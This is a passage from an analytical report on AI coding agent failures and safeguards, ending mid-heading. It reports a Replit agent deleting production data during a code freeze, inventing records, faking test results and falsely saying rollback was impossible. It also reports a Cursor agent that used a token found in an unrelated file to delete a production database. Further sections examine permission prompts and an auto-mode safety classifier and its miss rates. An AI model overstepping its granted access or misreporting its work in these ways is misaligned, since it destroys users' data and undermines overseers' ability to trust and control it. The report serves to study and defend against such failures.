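Lemkin also declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing more without explicit permission. On 18 July he found the production database empty. When he asked, the agent confirmed that it had deleted the data during the freeze. It said the lost data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It also said that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. By the next day Lemkin had found that the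 rollback worked. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it almost immediately.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible". According to SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, the company later confirmed that the data had been recovered and blamed "hallucination" for the agent's claim that recovery was impossible.

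The claims about the invented people, the false test reports and the wording of the freeze rest on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. He didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as the technology site The Stack points out. He said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but accounts differ on whether those warnings concerned the invented people, as The Register has it, or the freeze, as in SaaStr's own account.

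Many headlines quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and its rating of the disaster as 95 out of 100. These statements are poor evidence of why it deleted the data. Lemkin's question, like Yue's to OpenClaw, already contained much of what the agent then admitted. The agent also made mistakes about facts that are easier to check. It said it had destroyed "months of work" when the project was eight days old, and it was wrong about the rollback. SaaStr's account also says that the agent panicked after its database queries came back empty. A log could show whether the queries came back empty, but not whether anything in the model resembled panic.

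### One source for everything

Lemkin relied on the agent to write the software, to report whether it worked, and to tell him whether he could undo the damage. He wasn't complacent in the way the simulator participants were. If testing took 80% of the hundred or so hours he put in, he spent about 80 hours checking. But clicking through an application shows only what appears on the screen, so he couldn't tell from a page listing a thousand executives whether they existed.

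By 18 July Lemkin had caught the agent in several false reports, yet he believed its claim that the database could not be rolled back, possibly because it was bad news. People tend to believe an employee who admits that damage is permanent, because someone who has ruined something has a motive to play it down. An agent's admission doesn't deserve that extra trust, because the model has no job or reputation to protect. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the claim.

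Challenging it would have taken little effort. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes a feature, launched two months earlier, that saved the database along with the code at each checkpoint. Users could preview an old checkpoint on a separate copy of the data without affecting the live application. Replit's quick-start guide also said that a rollback covered database changes, and The Stack suggests that Lemkin should have read the guide.

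That criticism is fair, but Replit deserves some of it too. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Replit had given users an agent that would answer questions about the product without them.

Replit's rollbacks have since changed. According to its current documentation, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user chooses to include it, and restoring a production database is a separate procedure. Someone who remembers from 2025 that a rollback restores everything would now be wrong.

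### What a check costs

The time, money and skill it takes to check a piece of work depend on the user as well as the task. These are rough estimates for an application like Lemkin's.

| Question | How to find out | Cost for someone who can't code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the database empty? | Open it and count the records | A minute |
| Can a rollback restore it? | Preview an earlier checkpoint | A few minutes |
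| Are the people in it real? | Look up a random sample | An hour or two |
| Does the application handle every input correctly? | Try as many inputs as possible | Days, and never complete |
| Can work in development change live data? | Inspect how the databases connect | Impossible without help |
| Can a stranger read customers' records? | Carry out a security review | Impossible without help |

For the third question, suppose 5% of 4,000 records are invented. A random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one invented record (1 − 0.95^60), and checking the sample takes two hours at two minutes per record. Lemkin said the agent had created a 4,000-record database full of fictional people, so checking one record would probably have exposed the problem.

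A user who can't check an agent's work can't throw away its bad attempts, so all of the agent's errors end up in the result. The user also can't learn from experience how many errors there are.

The user may not even know which questions to ask. According to SaaStr's account, the company never imagined that the preview and the live application would share one database. A developer might well have asked about that on the first day. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) notes that people with little programming knowledge may struggle to spot security holes in the applications they create.

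### Judging work outside one's own field

Lemkin's experience is a single case, with an agent from mid-2025. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well people in a similar position find errors when they are trying to. The ten participants were marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each reviewed eight language-model analyses of a television company's sales and listed the shortcomings. They saw a plain-language explanation of each analysis but not the code.

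Virk and Liu tried hard to make participants careful. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Noticing this takes no statistics, yet only five of the ten did. Most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge.

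In a second survey, 18 new participants saw the explanations broken into separate steps, and half the time each step came with two alternative methods. Eight of nine people noticed the single price when they saw only the steps, but four of nine did when they also saw the alternatives, perhaps because the technical options distracted them. On four other tasks, people found more flaws when they saw alternatives. With nine people per version, these differences are only suggestive.

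Virk and Liu didn't give the same analyses to professional analysts, so the results can't show how many of the misses came from lack of expertise. Some of the flaws, such as reporting an error measure that is hard to interpret, are also matters of judgement. But the participants had an advantage that Lemkin lacked, because Virk and Liu had corrected the explanations to describe the code faithfully.

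Professional developers miss errors too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 of them in Bangladesh. All but one (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain. A single such experience is enough to answer yes, so these figures don't measure how often it happens. More usefully, the survey found that developers who read the code carefully accepted fewer bugs, although this is a correlation in self-reported data. Users who can't read code can't check it this way.

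Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a more encouraging picture of non-programmers. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task rather than their skill at coding. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

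The model also judged whether the session achieved what the user wanted. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved code change that matched the request. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
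|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Troubled sessions that the user abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise came between novice and intermediate, so people with a working knowledge of the problem did nearly as well as experts.

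This is a reason not to conclude from Virk and Liu's result that non-programmers shouldn't delegate technical work at all. Their participants knew marketing and still missed marketing errors, but they were reading a finished explanation of someone else's problem. A Claude Code user normally brings their own problem, sees the output and can ask for changes. Knowing a field may help people more with giving instructions and correcting results than with checking a description of a method.

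Anthropic's study measures success only within the session, however, so it can't show whether a script went on to give wrong answers for six months. A novice who is happy with a faulty script may count as a success, so the true gap between novices and experts could be wider than the table shows. But the ratings of expertise and success also overlap, which would make the gap look wider than it is. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests are more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as verified success. Lemkin's agent had also reported fake test results, and a model reading the transcript might have accepted them.

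### Checks that don't depend on the agent's word

Many vibe coders check very little. *Vibe Coding in Practice*, a 2025 review of practitioners' accounts, found that skipping quality checks was the most common practice, at 36%. In another 10% of cases, people handed the checking back to the AI, which gave some of them a false sense of security. But reading every line uses up the time the agent saved, as *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Several quicker checks would each have caught part of what went wrong at SaaStr.

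Software is usually checked with tests, which run a piece of the program and compare the result with the right answer. An agent that has misunderstood a request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests, so the right answers should come from somewhere else. Someone who can't code can still supply worked examples, such as a $200 ticket that costs $170 after a 15% discount. If ordinary software runs these examples and the agent can't edit them, the agent can't pass off a failure as a success. But the examples cover only what the user thought of, and nobody at SaaStr thought of the shared database. Tests also need somewhere safe to run, and Lemkin found that Replit couldn't guarantee to run a test without deleting a database.

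Lemkin now uses other models as reviewers. In a 2026 post on SaaStr's site, he describes having Claude Opus direct Replit's agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet and can call on a third model from OpenAI. When Replit's agent described a broken feature as the intended design, Claude got it to make the repair. So a second model can catch work the first wrongly called finished. But this is one user's account, and he also writes that he doesn't know how his applications are built, so he may not know what all three models missed.

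A second model that reviews an agent's work helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent leaves a serious error in 10 features out of 100, and the reviewer catches 80% of these errors. Two faulty features remain. But if five of the ten errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer misses those five and catches four of the others, so six remain. Two models from the same company may well share more errors than two from different companies. A reviewer that reads only the agent's summary can be misled by it, just as the user can.

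The user can catch false summaries by looking at the system itself, for example at the number of records, the list of backups or the test software's output. A record count will show that a table is empty, but not that 4,000 records describe fictional people. Any dashboard the agent built also needs checking.

A developer hired for two hours could have looked into questions that the user wouldn't think to ask, such as where the live data was, what the agent could change and whether anyone had tried restoring a backup. The developer should spend those hours on the riskiest parts, because reading a random 5% of the files would give only a 5% chance of opening the one with the fault. The developer might not notice that the executives are invented or that a discount is wrong, since that takes knowledge of the business, but the user could check those parts.

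### Trusting experts one can't check

People often rely on work they can't judge. Few patients can assess a surgeon's technique, and most people who hire an accountant couldn't find errors in their tax return. If that is reasonable, being unable to check an agent's code isn't by itself a reason not to have the agent write it.

But patients and clients have some basis for trusting these experts. Surgeons and accountants have track records and usually need qualifications. A professional body can stop them from practising. A client harmed by their negligence can sue, and an insurer may pay. These safeguards give experts a reason to be careful when nobody is watching, and they remove some of the worst experts from practice.

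Agents have the beginnings of a track record. Measurements such as time horizons show how often they succeed on test tasks, and some users have long experience with them. Lemkin reported in late 2025 that he had built more than ten applications with Replit's agent and that people had used them over 750,000 times. This is evidence that a non-programmer can build software that people want. It counts somewhat against *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, which concluded that, as of 2025, non-professionals would probably struggle to produce complex software this way. But the number of uses doesn't show whether the applications gave correct answers or kept data safe. A track record is reliable only to the extent that people notice failures, and it may stop applying when the company changes the model.

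The way liability is divided is much harder to defend. Masad responded quickly and sensibly by offering Lemkin a refund and beginning to separate development from production data, but refunding the fees doesn't compensate anyone for lost data. Replit's guide to vibe coding tells users that they needn't be developers, and that they decide whether the result is good enough and what to release. The final decision therefore falls to someone who may be unable to judge the work. Latif and colleagues make the general point that a model takes on none of the responsibility that used to come with writing code.

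For professional standards, programmers are a better comparison than surgeons, because most don't need a licence and people who can't code have always hired them. These clients rely on references, a contract and the programmer's wish to be hired again. A freelancer who invented customers and faked test results would probably lose the job and might face a lawsuit. Lemkin kept using Replit for practical reasons, but even if he had left, the agent itself would not have been affected.

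Even without those protections, a user can limit the damage from a failure. SaaStr let its agent build a new homepage but kept more than ten years of articles on WordPress, out of the agent's reach. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* gives the reason: "I can't trust the AI Agent with it."

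## PocketOS and the access token that allowed too much

SaaStr protected its articles by keeping them on a system its agent couldn't reach. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, had an agent working on staging, a separate copy of its system used for testing. But on 24 April 2026 the agent used an access token it had found in a file to delete the company's production database.

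### What happened on 24 April

The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from the hosting company Railway. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

During a routine job, the agent found that some login details didn't match what the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created this token to add and remove domain names for PocketOS's services. The agent used it to request the deletion through Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. The deletion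 took nine seconds.

Neither Crane nor Railway has explained why the volume turned out to be the production one. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but this is no better evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

The recent backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy, but on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

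After 30 hours, Crane was still waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, but his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the 30 hours as an outage. Railway later recovered the whole database. Some coverage came out too early to include this. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, for example, describes three months of data as permanently lost.

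### Crane's account and Railway's

Railway replied on its blog through Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and power of the token | He made it for managing domains, and nothing warned him that it could delete storage | It was a long-lived token with access to the whole account, and it was on the user's machine |
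| Choice of permissions | Every token has full power | Narrower tokens existed, but the process didn't make the right choice obvious |
| The deletion | One request destroyed production data without confirmation | The API obeyed a valid request, as it always had for automated scripts |
| The backups | They were in the same volume and went with it | Railway also kept copies offsite, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable |

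Crane was wrong that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and a login system that lets users grant outside apps specific permissions. But Abdelwahab is too generous to Railway in saying that "the right scope existed." A writer for The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, went through the process of creating a token and found that even the narrowest kind, a project token, could do anything within one environment. If PocketOS's domains pointed to its production service, as they presumably did, the narrowest token that could manage them could also have deleted the production database.

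Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway has since started delaying the deletion of backups, which suggests that the request did more than change how they appeared on the screen. Crane couldn't reach the backups, and for more than a day nobody could tell him whether a recent one had survived.

### What a token allows

When a server receives a request with an access token, it checks the token, not who is using it. If the token is valid and its scope, the set of actions it permits, includes the requested action, the server carries out the action. Railway's server treated the agent's request as it would a request from any script.

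Many tokens also have an expiry date. If Crane's token had stopped working an hour after he finished with the domains, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. A token that never expires remains dangerous until someone revokes it, even if everyone has forgotten which file it is in.

A company can also give an agent a separate account with its own permissions. The company can then see in its logs what the agent did, and can shut off the agent's access without locking out an employee. Amazon's Kiro agent lacked this separation when it used an engineer's elevated access to bypass a two-person approval rule. Railway's setup page for coding agents still shows an agent reporting that it is "signed in as you".

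An agent may also have access that its user never meant to grant. A coding agent on someone's computer can usually open any file that person can open, including old scripts, configuration files and saved logins. PocketOS gave its agent a task in staging but had left a token for the company's whole Railway account where the agent could find it. Users who review only the permissions they have approved may therefore badly underestimate what an agent can do. They can limit what it finds by running it under a separate user account or in a container that holds only the files for the job.

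Agents can also connect to Railway more safely through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and no token stays on the computer. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. At most, that is true of an agent that uses only this server. If a broad token is still on the disk, the agent can bypass the server with an ordinary web request, as it did in April.

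### Why "never delete" doesn't narrow a token

PocketOS's agent had safety instructions. The one it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands, which act on the saved history of a project's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting storage through an API isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, although its purpose was clear enough.

A better rule would only have made the model less likely to send the request. As with Yue's inbox, only a token with narrower permissions would have made the server reject it, because a request includes the token but not the user's instructions.

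*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents choose tools with more power than they need. The researchers gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. All six could do the job, but three had more power than it required. For example, an agent might be able to answer a question about a calendar either by reading the calendar or by searching the whole workspace. The weaker tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. Six models used an overpowered tool before trying all the weaker ones in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

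Failures made agents much more likely to choose an overpowered tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 35 it did so after trying two of the three weaker tools. The agent at PocketOS also reached for more power after something failed. The comparison isn't exact, because Yang and colleagues' agents chose among tools they had been offered. The study's definition is also strict, since a person whose first two tools had failed might reasonably try a stronger one.

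Instructions and warnings do help. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested labels showing the model how much power each tool had. On the larger models, the labels reduced premature use of the powerful tools by half to two thirds. But most models mainly delayed using the powerful tools until the standard ones had failed. The labels worked best when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, but the researchers concluded that developers still have to enforce limits outside the model.

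### Why people grant too much

Creating a narrow token takes more effort than giving the agent full access, because the user has to work out which permissions the job requires and find them in a menu. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) describes a fairly good menu from Supabase, a database host. The user picks the projects, chooses read or read-write access for each type of resource, and sets an expiry date up to a year away. But users can't edit a token's permissions afterwards, so anyone who forgets one must delete the token and make another.

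Many permission menus are also too coarse. Supabase's separates reading from writing but has no level that allows adding data but not deleting it. Until October 2026, anyone who connected an agent through Supabase's MCP server had to use a full-access token. The networking company ngrok introduced fine-grained tokens for its own MCP server only on 23 November, according to *Introducing fine-grained access tokens for ngrok* (Ren, 2026).

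Users often can't say in advance what an agent will need. An agent investigating a slow website may start with the logs, then need to read the database, and finally have to change a server setting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are useful because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that agents rely on access controls designed for people and conventional services, and argues that their authority should be able to change during a task.

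Least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires, dates to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder described it. In practice, companies assign permissions by job role, since nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this compromise is no longer necessary, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions from it each time. That would remove most of the setup effort. *Authorization Architectures* warns, though, that requests can be ambiguous and that an attacker who manipulates the prompt can obtain more access than the user intended. It recommends measuring how many attacks such systems stop, how often they wrongly refuse an action, and how much work they make for users.

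Finally, access often remains after the task is finished. An unnecessary token causes no visible problem, so people have little reason to look for it. On Railway, only the person who had created a workspace token could see or revoke it until November, when Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that administrators could too. Before that, if someone left, their colleagues couldn't see which of that person's workspace tokens still worked.

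### How common excess access is

Researchers have measured parts of the problem. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents, and confirmed that 6,590 (9.6%) took actions beyond what the user's task required. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 agent set-ups that developers had published on GitHub. In 6.2% of them, the settings or skills approved a broad range of commands in advance. The researchers counted approvals written in the set-up files, not actions that agents took, and their sample favoured projects that advertise their use of agents.

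Explicit limits on agents seem to be rare. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found declared permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, or 0.5%, compared with 33% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. When a file declares no permissions, the product's defaults still apply, so the agent doesn't necessarily have unlimited access. But the finding suggests that most developers rely on those defaults.

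*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 servers that agents connect to. About 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, which people have to store somewhere, and 41% required no authentication. One of the servers without authentication exposed more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names and contact details, though some others may offer only public information.

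These percentages may understate the risk, because a scan of agent settings or skills would probably have missed the PocketOS token, which was in an unrelated file. Researchers could measure the risk better by placing harmless decoy tokens on consenting developers' machines and recording how many the agents could read and how many they tried to use.

### Adding a domain name with the least access

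Suppose a rental company wants an agent to make its booking site available at bookings.example.com. The agent has to tell the hosting company to accept visitors under that name. It must also add a record to the domain name system (DNS), the directory browsers use to find the right server.

| The agent needs to | It doesn't need to |
|---|---|
| See the name and status of the booking service | See other projects, stored passwords or customer data |
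| Attach one new domain to that service | Remove domains, publish code, or change or delete storage |
| Add one DNS record for the new name | Change or delete existing records, including those that direct the company's email |
| Check whether the new address works | Create tokens, invite users or change billing details |

The token could expire after a day or two, since DNS changes sometimes take hours to spread. If the agent has its own identity, the company can later see which records the agent added.

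Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't improve the agent's judgement. If an agent does something drastic and wrong in one task out of a thousand, a company that gives it 20 tasks every working day should expect this about once every ten weeks. With Crane's token, the result might be a missing database, while with the permissions in the left-hand column it might be a broken web address, which someone can fix by removing a record.

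A hosting company may not offer a token this narrow, as Railway apparently didn't. A customer could then write a small program that holds the broad token and accepts only requests to attach a new domain to the booking service. The program has to run somewhere the agent can't read its files, or the agent could find the token there too. For a job that comes up twice a year, it would be easier to have a person do it.

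### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS. PocketOS did leave a powerful token where an agent could read it, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. The Daily WTF assumes that the token was in the company's shared code, but neither Crane nor Railway says so. Giving the agent a routine staging job was reasonable, but PocketOS over-delegated by giving it too much access, and Crane didn't know how much access the token gave.

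The agent's decision was bad even on the information it had. Deleting storage is an extreme way to deal with mismatched login details, and nobody had given the agent that token for the job. A human contractor who did the same would deserve much of the blame. Since an agent can't compensate anyone, responsibility for its conduct falls in practice on Anthropic, which trained the model, and on Cursor, which built the product around it.

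Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. The Daily WTF replies that, for outside MCP tools, Cursor's protection is to ask the user to approve each action, which users can switch off. But the agent sent its request from the command line, not through an MCP tool, and Crane doesn't say which approvals he had switched on, so it is hard to tell whether Cursor's protection failed or PocketOS had disabled it.

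Railway's API deleted data immediately, while a user who deleted it through the website could have restored it for 48 hours. Railway has since removed this difference. Crane wants services to demand a confirmation that an agent can't supply. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud providers' APIs don't ask for one, and considers narrow, well-guarded tokens the proper protection. That is reasonable, but it makes Railway look worse, because Railway didn't offer its customers a token narrow enough to follow the advice. PocketOS could have avoided the deletion by removing the token from a file. But only Railway could have protected every customer who made the same mistake, so it seems fair to hold it responsible for much of the damage.

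### Two reports from autumn 2026

In October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the report relied on unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, denied the report. Priestley (2026) writes in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation blamed human error and found that no AI was involved. A backup had also failed, and the premiere moved to 2027. Unless better evidence appears, this shouldn't count as a second case like PocketOS.

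The other report is closer, though it rests on one developer's Reddit post, since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of the developer's files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and that ten recovery tasks had gone well. In the eleventh, the agent cleared out a test area containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the live files, and it followed the pointers and deleted those files.

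If the post is accurate, the agent didn't search for a token or try to gain more access. But here too, a job in a test area destroyed live data that the agent had no need to change, and an instruction didn't prevent it. Running the agent under an account that could read the live data but not delete it would have prevented the loss.

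## The test of 1,053 people approving an agent's commands

When an agent has enough access to do damage, the last safeguard is often a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people use these prompts, in which participants approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

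### The experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

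Anthropic tested auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model approves or blocks commands in the user's place, on the same commands. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. Auto mode and the testers both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

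| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Having the testers review every command on top of auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

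Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. That resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also get through more of them, so they could be overrepresented in the late group. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they were already missing about five in six early on.

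Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Someone who refused every seventh prompt without reading any would have stopped dangerous commands about as often. The result therefore doesn't show whether testers didn't read the commands, read them but didn't recognise the danger, or recognised it but assumed the commands would do no real harm in a test environment.

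### Prompts and plans

People who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions start approving without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the August figure was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The rate is more concerning in light of the experiment and what users do to avoid prompts altogether.

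By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

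*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a problem with the user's review in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt told the user too little (a few reports involved both). For instance, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, and reading such a prompt more carefully wouldn't help much.

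Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, because people don't always notice a habit forming. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

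Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but 3% of requests to approve a single action, so the same people who click through prompts do object to some things. This is probably partly because they can understand a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, whereas plans give users much more information. Plans are also rarer, and users see them while still thinking about what they want.

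But people often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach or having forgotten to mention a requirement. The 39% is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they catch the harmful ones. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. Plans also can't cover decisions that the agent makes later. A plan for PocketOS's staging job would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent decided to do so only after the login details failed to match.

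### Fewer prompts in plainer words

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described every action in plain language.

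Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The figure rises to 68% when a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow, is excluded. Their task was easier than the testers' because they could understand every prompt. They also saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal, so they didn't have time to get into the habit of approving everything.

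*Oversight Has a Capacity*, a paper from June 2026, argues that asking people to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one, while a reviewer on the three-hundredth clicks "approve". Suppose a filter picks five commands out of 300 for a user to review, with an 80% chance of including the one dangerous command. If the user catches that command half the time when it is shown, the overall chance of stopping it is 40%. A user who sees all 300 and performs like Anthropic's late-session testers has a 5% chance of stopping it.

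Yan's results support only part of this. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through, and participants reviewed only the other ten, including all seven that overreached. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than participants who saw every prompt. Removing harmless prompts didn't by itself make people more likely to refuse the rest, but eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the argument about fatigue may still be right. Participants who could set rules in advance did worst. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

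### How auto mode works

Auto mode lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review, since users can normally undo those edits with version control. A second model reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so a persuasive excuse or a planted instruction can't directly affect its decision. It first checks actions quickly, then reasons at more length about any it flags as suspicious.

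When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user gets ordinary approval prompts again. Broad rules, such as "allow anything in Python", don't apply in auto mode.

Anthropic's March article gives an example that closely resembles the PocketOS deletion a month later. An agent runs into a login error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode is meant to block this, because somebody may have created those tokens for a different job. (PocketOS was using Cursor, so auto mode had no chance to intervene.)

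The March version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode didn't review file edits.

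Anthropic has since strengthened the check. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the check works in ordinary use.

Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026 and became the default on 14 August for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps too. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, at least in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

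Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and in March it conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The advice is sensible for people who do check, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that few do. A user who follows the advice at the end of a long session may be less safe than one who ignores it.

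### Harm in real sessions

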